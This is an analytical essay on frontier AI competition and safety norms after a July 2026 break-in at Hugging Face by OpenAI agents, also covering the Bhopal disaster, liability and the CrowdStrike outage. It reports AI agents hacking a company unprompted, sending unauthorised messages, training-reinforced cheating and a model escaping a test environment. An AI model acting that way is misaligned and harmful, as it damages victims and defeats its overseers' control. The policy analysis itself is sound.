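A short pause by the leader makes the race closer and more dangerous, while a pause by the runner-up reduces the pressure on the leader. But if A lost more than 0.8, B would be so far ahead that the race would be safer than at the start.

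When A loses only 0.2, it still wins, but with half the safety it had before it stopped for repairs, because each developer expects the other to cut corners. If A could convince B that it would keep complete safety from then on, B could win with safety just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 20%. So in the model, the race is worst when a leading developer fails, stops briefly and comes back determined to make up the lost time.

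### The competitor clauses

The large developers' safety policies already take rivals' behaviour into account. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

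The clause may not survive, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which rated the company's Astra model as a critical hacking risk, still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

Anthropic changed its position more sharply. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy set the protections required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause. An executive explained, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

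Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. An appendix makes some promises that depend on competitors. In one, Anthropic says it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or has dramatically sped up AI progress, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have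 a significant lead".

This promise resembles Armstrong and colleagues' formula because it ties the developer's caution to its lead. It could start to apply if a rival's failure left Anthropic clearly ahead, and would no longer apply if Anthropic lost its lead through its own failure. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve.

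Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, lists rivals' models among the factors to weigh before a release. It says that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Google says its security recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them".

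According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the policy has had four versions since May 2024. The latest, dated 17 April 2026, is stricter in one respect, because it adds a lower tier of warning thresholds. But whereas OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, Google makes the comparison with rivals' models in an internal assessment, so outsiders might not notice if a rival's model had changed the decision.

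None of these clauses lets a developer relax its safeguards just because a rival has had an accident. OpenAI's applies only when a rival releases a dangerous system, and most of the activity in July came from a model that was never meant for release. The clauses are more likely to help a race spread than start one, because if one developer rushed out a poorly protected model to win a failed competitor's customers, the others' policies would give them some room to follow.

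### How weak rules can lower safety

Legislators might try to prevent such a race and end up reducing safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that creates general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. The technology has only two attributes, safety and performance, and the creator sets the starting level of both. Across a wide range of settings in the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can leave the final product less safe than no rules at all.

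An invented example shows one way this could happen. A creator supplies 5 units of safety and a hospital software firm adds 2, making 7. The creator would like to supply less but fears that the software firm would not make up the difference and hospitals would stop buying. A law then requires the software firm to bring the total to 6. The creator can now cut its share to 4, knowing that the firm must add 2, and the product ends up with 6 units of safety instead of 7.

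The result depends on the law leaving the creator unregulated, so it does not apply to every weak rule. It also concerns a supply chain, not a race between rival labs. In the same model, appropriate standards for both creators and specialists can leave all of them better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared rules, which it says would stop cautious labs from being left behind. The danger after a failure, then, would be a law that put the burden on hospitals and banks because they were easier to regulate than the labs.

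### When disclosure becomes expensive

Precautions can also weaken without anyone deciding to cut them if developers stop hearing about one another's accidents. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a company $100 million in legal bills and lost business, while hiding it costs nothing unless it is exposed, and then costs $300 million. Hiding it is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below one in three. If harsher treatment by customers and courts then doubles the cost of admitting an incident to $200 million, hiding it is cheaper up to a chance of two in three. When companies hide incidents, rivals learn less about what went wrong and may repeat it.

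When they drafted their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR's investigators worried that bad publicity would discourage other developers from disclosing incidents. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents within about two months of OpenAI, so OpenAI's bad publicity didn't deter them. But Reuters had to expose the wiki affair, and a company may find it easier to disclose an incident while several others are doing the same. A better test would be an incident that only the developer knew about, after a competitor had been badly hurt by admitting to something similar.

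The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn only how capable the others are, so the findings on knowledge don't necessarily favour keeping incidents secret. An incident report explains how an accident happened, which can help a rival avoid it. But it often reveals capability too, and an account of agents breaking into another company's servers certainly does.

### Sputnik and the China argument

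Governments can draw the same lesson as rival companies. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but the rocket that carried it could also carry a warhead, and many Americans took the launch as proof that their country had fallen behind. When the United States first tried to launch a satellite, that December, the rocket exploded on the launch pad. Within a year of Sputnik, the country had set up NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and had approved funding for science teaching. In the 1960 presidential campaign John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

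A foreign government may see an AI break-in as a display of power, like Sputnik, even though Sputnik was a success and the break-in is a failure. If agents can break into a technology company without being asked, their makers' government could presumably have it done on purpose. The agents in the July 2026 break-in were American, so Beijing had more reason than Washington to react as the Americans did in 1957. Washington might instead conclude that it should not slow down the companies that had given it such an advantage. Much of the American response to Sputnik went into new institutions, so the comparison supports a forecast of more spending and haste better than one of fewer precautions. OpenAI scientist Alex Zhao preferred a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*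 (2026), Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

People who want the United States to keep its pace usually cite competition with China. They argue that AI will give the leading country military and economic power, and that an accident at an American company would not make China slow down. In their view, a pause would therefore hand the technology to an authoritarian government without making anyone safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects statements of this view. At the Paris summit, Vice-President Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that authoritarian regimes had already used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. OpenAI told the US government that it faced "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google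 wrote of a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". The argument has since come up in Senate hearings.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation, and going faster makes a country more secure. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so Abiri argues that a country would be giving up lasting protection for a few months' advantage. Abiri also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier first, then biological weapons, and eventually to lead to AI systems that nobody can control.

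The point about security is the most persuasive, because a dangerous model can harm the country that built it. The evidence on innovation is weaker, since much of the research on how rules affect it concerns environmental law, and OpenAI's account of its pauses shows that precautions can cause real delays. The shrinking gap makes racing less worthwhile, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, competitors take the most risks when the race is close. Abiri may be right that racing is foolish, but the shrinking gap would still make it more likely.

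### Whether a shared fright would slow the race

A serious failure might frighten everyone enough to make winning seem less valuable. The model represents this as lower enmity (*e*), which measures how much better it is to win than to see a rival succeed. In the worked example, A's pause cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 and raised the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. If the fright also halved enmity, from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader's safety would return to 0.5 and the chance of disaster to 50%. At an enmity of 0.2 or below, the leader could choose complete safety.

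Signs of such a fright appeared in 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the Hugging Face incident had begun a wider change in how the labs thought about scaling safely. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports Altman's view that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

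But fear does not remove the incentive to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by going ahead whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone held back. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* that progress could outrun human control, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

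A developer can pause without giving up the race for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one lab stops its work on more capable models, moves those staff to safety research and products, and resumes if the others don't follow. This would limit what the lab could lose and what a rival could gain by ignoring the pause. Irving also disputes the blogger Scott Alexander's view that companies would agree to a conditional pause more easily than to an outright one. A conditional promise would commit them to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies don't usually do.

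The rivals' response would depend largely on whom they blamed. A developer that thought its own models might do the same would have good reason to slow down, while one that blamed a careless competitor would mainly see a chance to get ahead. Later break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google made it harder for those companies to treat the problem as OpenAI's alone.

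## The dispute over warning shots: stronger safety norms, or little change

People who study AI risk call an incident a warning shot if it is alarming enough to change behaviour but small enough to recover from. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that many observers called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot within three days of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI later called it a warning shot "for us and for the world". The label may be premature, since whether it fits depends partly on how people respond. Some writers expect an incident like this to strengthen safety norms across the industry, while others expect a few weeks of alarm and then a return to old habits.

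### A reputation that rivals share

Outsiders see little of a developer's testing, so they judge the developer partly by its industry's record. The economist Jean Tirole argued in 1996 that when people can observe each member of a group only imperfectly, the members share a collective reputation, and newcomers can suffer for what earlier members did. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) applied the idea to whole industries.

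A shared reputation gives each firm a reason to care about its rivals' precautions. Suppose one of ten equal firms will have an accident unless somebody prevents it, and the accident would cost that firm $100 million and each of the others $30 million. That firm would spend up to $100 million to prevent it, but the ten together would gain from spending up to $370 million. The other nine therefore have a reason to demand more safety than the firm would choose for itself.

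Each of the nine would also prefer to leave the demands to the others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, counts this free riding among the obstacles to self-regulation. Another obstacle is adverse selection, in which careless firms join a scheme to benefit from the reputation of careful ones. A few frontier developers can probably monitor one another more easily than hundreds of chemical companies can. But the argument fails if the competitive effect is larger than the contagion effect, because a developer has no reason to prevent a rival's accidents if the customers it gains outweigh the harm to its own reputation.

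### Share prices after chemical accidents

On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and public outreach that they began to introduce in late 1989. A vice-president of Dow Chemical explained that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

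To test that belief, Barnett and King studied how smaller accidents affected other firms' share prices between 1980 and 2000. They found 359 possible accidents in a newspaper search and kept 92, after dropping those with too little information, those that hurt nobody, those that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal itself, which they considered too extreme. For each of 735 firms with chemical operations, they calculated how much the share price over the five days after each accident differed from what its usual relationship with the stock market would predict. If a share normally moves in step with the market, and the market rises 1% while the share falls 0.1%, its "abnormal return" is −1.1%.

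Before Bhopal, an accident at one firm lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. That loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and Responsible Care, then fell to almost nothing. Firms that had accidents lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period, only slightly more than their rivals lost between Bhopal and Responsible Care. Barnett and King tested whether the later improvement reflected fading memories of Bhopal and found no significant effect of time since the disaster.

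A disaster made firms more vulnerable to one another's mistakes, and they set up shared rules. It is less clear whether the losses drove them to do so, and Barnett and King decline to say. It is also uncertain how much the rules improved safety. The programme had no outside auditor, and earlier research had found that its members cut pollution no faster than other firms. Barnett and King suspect that it worked mainly by reassuring people, through plant tours and prompt information after accidents, though they did not measure this. Accidents at members' plants did less harm to the rest of the industry, but members were no better protected than firms that had never joined.

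There is some evidence that the programme made plants safer as well as calming investors. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and concluded that membership reduced accidents. The investors' reaction is not itself evidence that safety improved.

Bhopal killed thousands of people, and the chemical industry still took five years to act. That seems to be strong evidence against a quick change in AI after the July break-in, which killed nobody. But Barnett and King quote a point from the risk researchers Paul Slovic and Elke Weber that partly offsets this. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little lasting disturbance because everyone understands trains, while a small incident in a poorly understood system can have much larger social consequences if people take it as a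 sign of worse to come. A break-in that groups of AI agents organised themselves is surely an incident of the second kind.

### How a precaution becomes a legal standard

A court can impose a precaution before the industry has agreed on it. In the United States, a company is negligent if its failure to take reasonable care harms someone. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that judges often look to an industry's customs but do not have to accept them. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver would have cost little compared with the cargo lost because the tug didn't have one.

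The same reasoning could apply to an AI lab. Suppose better monitoring would cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 million loss to outsiders from 10% to 2%. It would save outsiders an average of $40 million a year, so a court could find it unreasonable for the lab not to have it, even if no other lab did. A developer that counts only its own losses can ignore harm to other people, but negligence law makes it pay for some of that harm.

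An incident makes the next one easier to foresee, and it can also show which precautions are available. OpenAI has published a list of its own, which includes more isolated test environments, tighter control over access to model weights and more monitoring of the models' written reasoning. A developer that had a similar accident in 2027 without such measures would find it hard to argue that nobody knew better. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can gain legal weight in the same way, and give the example of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. (One of the paper's four authors works at Hugging Face, but the paper came out a year before the break-in.)

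This route is slow, however, because it requires a victim with a provable loss and a case that reaches judgment, and companies often prefer to settle. The threat of liability may still influence developers before a court rules, but they can only guess how much care a judge would expect.

### Pressure from staff, insurers and voters

Insurers and researchers can demand precautions sooner than a court can. According to a broker quoted by Barnett and King, insurers had "an excuse to say no" to chemical businesses after Bhopal, including those that posed no danger to the public. AI labs also depend on researchers who could work elsewhere, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed July's warning about the pace of development.

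Public opinion also leans toward stricter AI regulation. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, wanted more regulation, while 12% wanted less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) compared five national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently.

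It is hard to attribute much of this to the break-in, because Navigator's figure had risen by only six points since December 2025 and much else happened in those ten months. Public demand also does not determine government policy. Hendrix notes that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### Why an alarm might change little

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. They want governments to stop its development but advise against waiting for a warning shot to prompt this. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the book's website, they argue that the warning may be too ambiguous. They think an AI "a tenth of the way to superintelligence" is more likely to misbehave in rare and clumsy ways than to destroy a tenth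 of the planet, and developers have an interest in explaining such misbehaviour away.

A disaster that people survive would also probably involve a much weaker AI than the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear, so people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, labs might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think that societies respond well to shocks in general. The possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory could have persuaded governments to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses, but in August 2025 that research was continuing largely unhindered. They acknowledge in a note that the US government was by then inclined to stop funding it, so the example is closer to a late and partial response than to no response.

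They do allow for one way a small disaster could have a large effect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. A minor AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for such a ban.

Incidents before July 2026 give the sceptics some support. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August, lists some that had little political effect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress held a hearing, but it also covered quantum and cloud computing. Over the following winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of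 records. In April Anthropic disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages.

The Mexican thefts did far more damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, but the break-in prompted a congressional subcommittee's leaders and fifteen state attorneys general to send letters to OpenAI. The essay suggests that presentation made much of the difference, because this time the labs themselves stressed that the events mattered. But human attackers were behind both hacking campaigns, so officials may have seen them as ordinary crime with better tools.

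People disagree even about what the July incident showed. Three months later, Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly, and that journalists had accepted the industry's dramatic account of how powerful the agents were. Readers who agree will want better engineering at OpenAI, but may see no need for anyone else to change.

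Even a warning that everyone understood might not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers who share the damage from a disaster no matter who causes it. Suppose a developer puts the chance of disaster at 10% whether it or its rival goes first. If it concludes from an incident that a disaster would cost $200 billion and not $100 billion, its expected loss doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion either way, so it has no new reason to hold back. Most labs, though, probably think they are more careful than their rivals. If a developer puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 20%, the incident gives it a stronger reason to go first, because doing so now saves it $20 billion in expected losses, up from $10 billion.

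In this model, a warning shot works only if it changes the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for the harm they cause. The sceptics' model is therefore closer to the legal argument for norms than it first appears.

### Knowing what to fix

Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish an event that alarms people from one that shows them what to fix. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant pipe, and to see how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven crews that NASA later sent to land on the Moon did so. Alchemists had good reason to be alarmed when their colleagues went mad, but they didn't know that mercury was the poison, so they couldn't tell which substance to avoid.

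Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's AI labs to alchemists. They wrote in 2025 that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

OpenAI's investigation of the July incident found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. OpenAI believes the agents' unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. It also found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed along.

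This is more than alarm, but it doesn't yet identify the cause. OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. It also used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors that detect such behaviour, so they may work less well against something new. So far, developers have probably learned more from the incident about containing agents than about training agents that don't try to get out.

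The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) takes a more moderate position. Warnings are more useful if they come early, when systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to work on the problem. But the attention warnings attract may not produce a solution if the problem is hard enough. There are also reasons to expect fewer warnings as systems become more capable, whether or not they are safe.

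### How attention fades

A norm that depends on public pressure may last only as long as the pressure does. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a cycle that many public problems go through. At first, experts worry but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that somebody can solve the problem. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who benefits from the way things are. Some grow discouraged or bored, and public attention shifts to another issue. The original problem then gets only occasional attention, though more than it had before the cycle began.

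The last stage matters most for safety norms, because agencies and programmes created at the peak usually survive it. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in 1964 to fight poverty. It lasted in some form until 1981, long after public interest had peaked. A precaution is therefore more likely to last if it gets permanent staff or a legal basis while people are still worried than if it rests on a company's promise.

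Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. AI break-ins fit the first two conditions, since they have hurt only a few organisations while many people use the products, but they fit the third poorly because new models and incidents keep the subject in the news. The story "roared back to life" in late August, as the newsletter Platformer put it, after the outside investigators published their report. By October AI had become a higher priority for the public, but Navigator Research found that it still ranked behind inflation and the economy.

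Repeated incidents could also make people stop caring. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares name this problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI too early, when others rightly dismiss it. Once people are used to dismissing the concern, it is hard to raise again, even when AI has advanced enough to justify it.

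Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that people usually wait for a single alarm before they act. She thinks they more often respond to accumulating evidence and growing discussion, helped by a few people brave enough to speak up early. On this account, the incidents that Congress ignored before July still helped by making the break-in easier to believe. OpenAI's list of 19 incidents could equally well be accumulating evidence or a sign that such incidents are becoming routine. Much may depend on whether each new case is more serious than the last.

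### Whether preventing small incidents removes the warnings

If warnings drive precautions, preventing small incidents can also reduce precautions. Some people in AI safety argue that companies and governments put in roughly as much effort as the visible trouble seems to justify, so work that prevents minor incidents would mostly replace effort that those incidents would have prompted anyway. Warnings also lose their value once a failure could be irreversible. If these premises hold, and precautions are too weak when that point comes, some safety work could leave the world less prepared. The argument does not apply to work that has little effect on visible incidents, such as research on how to verify an AI treaty.

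How much the number of small incidents matters depends on how readily people respond to them. Suppose developers expect ten small incidents before their models become truly dangerous, and then a 4% chance of catastrophe. A precaution would halve the incidents to five and lower the chance of catastrophe to 3%. Each incident might also prompt a major reform that would remove nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

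| Chance that each incident prompts the reform | Risk of catastrophe without the precaution | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

With these invented numbers, the precaution does harm only if each incident has between about a 7% and a 48% chance of prompting the reform. Below that range, preventing some incidents loses little because people mostly ignore them, and above it, five incidents are enough to prompt the reform. A less effective reform would narrow or eliminate the range. If the reform only halved the remaining risk, the precaution would always help.

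The best reply is that an attempt does not have to succeed to serve as a warning. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in after its own monitoring raised an alarm, and the public learned more from that precaution because OpenAI published what it found. Researchers can also produce warnings deliberately. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how to set up controlled scenarios that would convince decision-makers.

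A blocked attack will usually frighten people less than one with a real victim, and the public may never hear of it. Platformer pointed out that nothing required OpenAI to release so much detail about what happened in July. The argument therefore supports making developers publish their near misses more than it supports leaving out the precautions. An accident that someone allows for its educational value may also be larger than they expected.

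### What each side expects next

Both views can explain the precautions that OpenAI announced within weeks of the break-in. They differ over what happens once those precautions become a commercial burden. If shared reputation matters most, developers should keep them and object when a rival drops one. The precautions should instead start to lapse the first time they delay a launch if public attention matters most, unless a law or a permanent body has taken over from that attention by then. A court ruling that treated one of the precautions as part of reasonable care would favour the first view, even if the public had forgotten about Hugging Face.

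The two sides also expect different reactions to the next incident of similar size. Sceptics who believe in the Lemoine effect expect a weaker one. The chemical industry's experience suggests a stronger one at first, since investors marked down the shares of blameless firms nearly four times as heavily after Bhopal as before it. But that reaction almost disappeared once Responsible Care was in place, so a muted response to another break-in could mean that people had lost interest or that they had good reason to be confident. The developer's own conduct would be better evidence, starting with whether it recognised its agents in less than the nine days OpenAI took.

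## Whether customers leave a developer that fails

Other developers will take a rival's safety failure more seriously if the rival loses customers because of it. Large software outages are only an analogy, but they show how businesses treat a supplier after a serious failure.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for protecting computers from intruders. Latka's *CrowdStrike Revenue Grew 29% to $3.95B in Its Outage Year* reports that the update called for 21 pieces of data where Falcon's code supplied 20, and that Windows machines running it crashed when they started. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million of these machines, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. They were less than 1% of all Windows machines but included computers at airlines, hospitals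 and payment networks. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights in five days. Parametrix, a company that models outages for insurers, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion.

Very few customers left CrowdStrike. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company's gross retention was over 97% in the quarter to 31 October 2024, down by less than half a percentage point. Gross retention is the share of revenue from a year earlier that remains after subtracting what departed customers paid. CrowdStrike (2025) still reported 97% the following June.

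The damage appeared in net retention, which also counts what the remaining customers add or cut. Latka reports that it fell from 119% in January 2024 to 112% a year later, meaning that customers who had paid $100 a year earlier now paid $112. CrowdStrike began that year with about $3.4 billion in annual contracts, so the seven-point drop comes to roughly $240 million, four times the $60.1 million it recorded in direct expenses after insurance. Some of the drop would probably have happened anyway, since the company's growth had been slowing for years.

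Much of the rest came from the discounts, free extra products and free subscription extensions that CrowdStrike offered to keep customers. If a customer pays $120,000 for a year and gets three more months free, its annual rate drops to $96,000, although it has neither left nor asked for a refund. Counting only departures would have missed most of the cost.

CrowdStrike's share price fell 11% on the day of the outage and by more than a third within about two weeks, but had recovered by November. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* records that shareholders had sued by 30 July 2024. Delta sued that October over losses it put at more than $500 million, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of its claims to proceed. CrowdStrike's lawyers had argued that Delta's contract capped the company's liability at a few million dollars. If courts enforce such caps, a failure can cost customers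 far more than it costs the supplier.

Two years after it caused one of the largest outages in history, CrowdStrike (2026) reported record new business for the quarter to July 2026 and a rise in both its retention rates. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, gave some of the credit to "the Mythos moment", when alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model persuaded more businesses that AI needed securing. In November CrowdStrike moved to consolidate its market by agreeing to buy Zscaler, another large security company, for about $43.9 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026).

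### Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare

Two more outages in late 2025 had a similar commercial result. On 20 October a fault left one of the main databases at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing provider, without a working internet address. The disruption lasted about 15 hours and affected banks, government sites and popular apps. On 18 November an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, and took X and ChatGPT offline. Cloudflare had a second, shorter outage on 5 December.

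Neither company's sales show customers leaving. AWS's revenue grew 24% year over year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 20% the quarter before, and Cloudflare's grew by about a third. But revenue is slow to reflect departures because customers under contract keep paying, and demand for AI was raising revenue across the cloud industry. Some customers may have moved part of their work without visibly affecting these totals.

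Financial regulators took more interest. Britain had powers to supervise critical suppliers to banks directly, but it had not yet applied them to any company when AWS failed. The chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to the government to ask why. The EU's financial supervisors published a list of 19 critical technology suppliers on 18 November, coincidentally the day of the Cloudflare outage. They had been working on the list for months.

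The EU list included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Cloudflare, OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks can buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the large cloud providers, and a cautious compliance department may prefer a supplier that regulators already watch. After an AI failure, a bank might therefore keep the same model but buy it from a larger company.

### Why customers stayed

CrowdStrike's Falcon runs on every machine a customer owns, so replacing it means testing a competitor's program and installing it on thousands of machines. Moving a large business from one cloud to another can take years. Many of these customers had also signed long contracts, and CrowdStrike extended some of those contracts by adding free months.

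It was also unclear whether a competitor would be safer. Other security programs need similar access to the machines they protect and also receive frequent updates. Nine days after the AWS outage, Microsoft's cloud had a serious outage too. Customers may also reasonably expect a supplier to be careful for a while after an embarrassing failure.

AI customers can leave much more easily than CrowdStrike's could. Many subscriptions run from month to month, and a programmer can often switch a product to another model by changing a few lines of code, though the new model will need testing. *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp, found at the start of 2026 that about 4% of business customers cancelled each month at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If that rate held for a year and nobody came back, each would lose about 39% of its customers. CrowdStrike lost about 3% of its revenue base. These figures aren't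 strictly comparable, because the first is a share of customers and the second a share of revenue, and small customers probably cancel most often.

Leaving a developer may become harder as businesses build agents on its tools. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) describes an August survey of 169 organisations with at least 100 employees. Of the 75 that used OpenAI's agent tools, 52 had made them the main system for coordinating their agents. Among all respondents, 28% said their main concern about letting an AI developer hold that role was inflexibility, and 16% said it was being locked in to one supplier.

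### What businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic

The best public record of AI buying comes from Ramp, which uses card and bill payments from more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp counts a business as a developer's customer in any month when it pays that developer any amount. The table gives the shares as Ramp first published them, except for September's, which come from its later index.

| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Gap in points |
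|---|---|---|---|
| April (older method) | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | 1.5 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 3.2 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp then changed its method to capture more spending by larger customers, which explains most of the apparent jump between April and May. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* puts the real change in May at a gain of 2.5 points for Anthropic and a loss of 0.1 points for OpenAI.

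OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, so August was the first full month in which worried buyers could have cancelled. OpenAI's share rose by about 0.1 points that month, after falling by the same amount in both May and June. Anthropic's share rose by only 0.3 points in August, compared with 1.4 in June. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that overall AI adoption was also slowing. Ramp later lowered both August figures by 0.3 points, which left the gap between the two companies unchanged.

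If buyers had been leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, its main rival, Anthropic's gains should have sped up. But this is a weak test because Anthropic had disclosed break-ins of its own on 30 July, and the summer's news could have cost both companies some sales without changing the gap between them. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gained fastest, with its share rising from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October. It was not among the four developers whose models had made news by breaking into other companies. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, compares its rise to Anthropic's and credits a good coding product and a popular agent.

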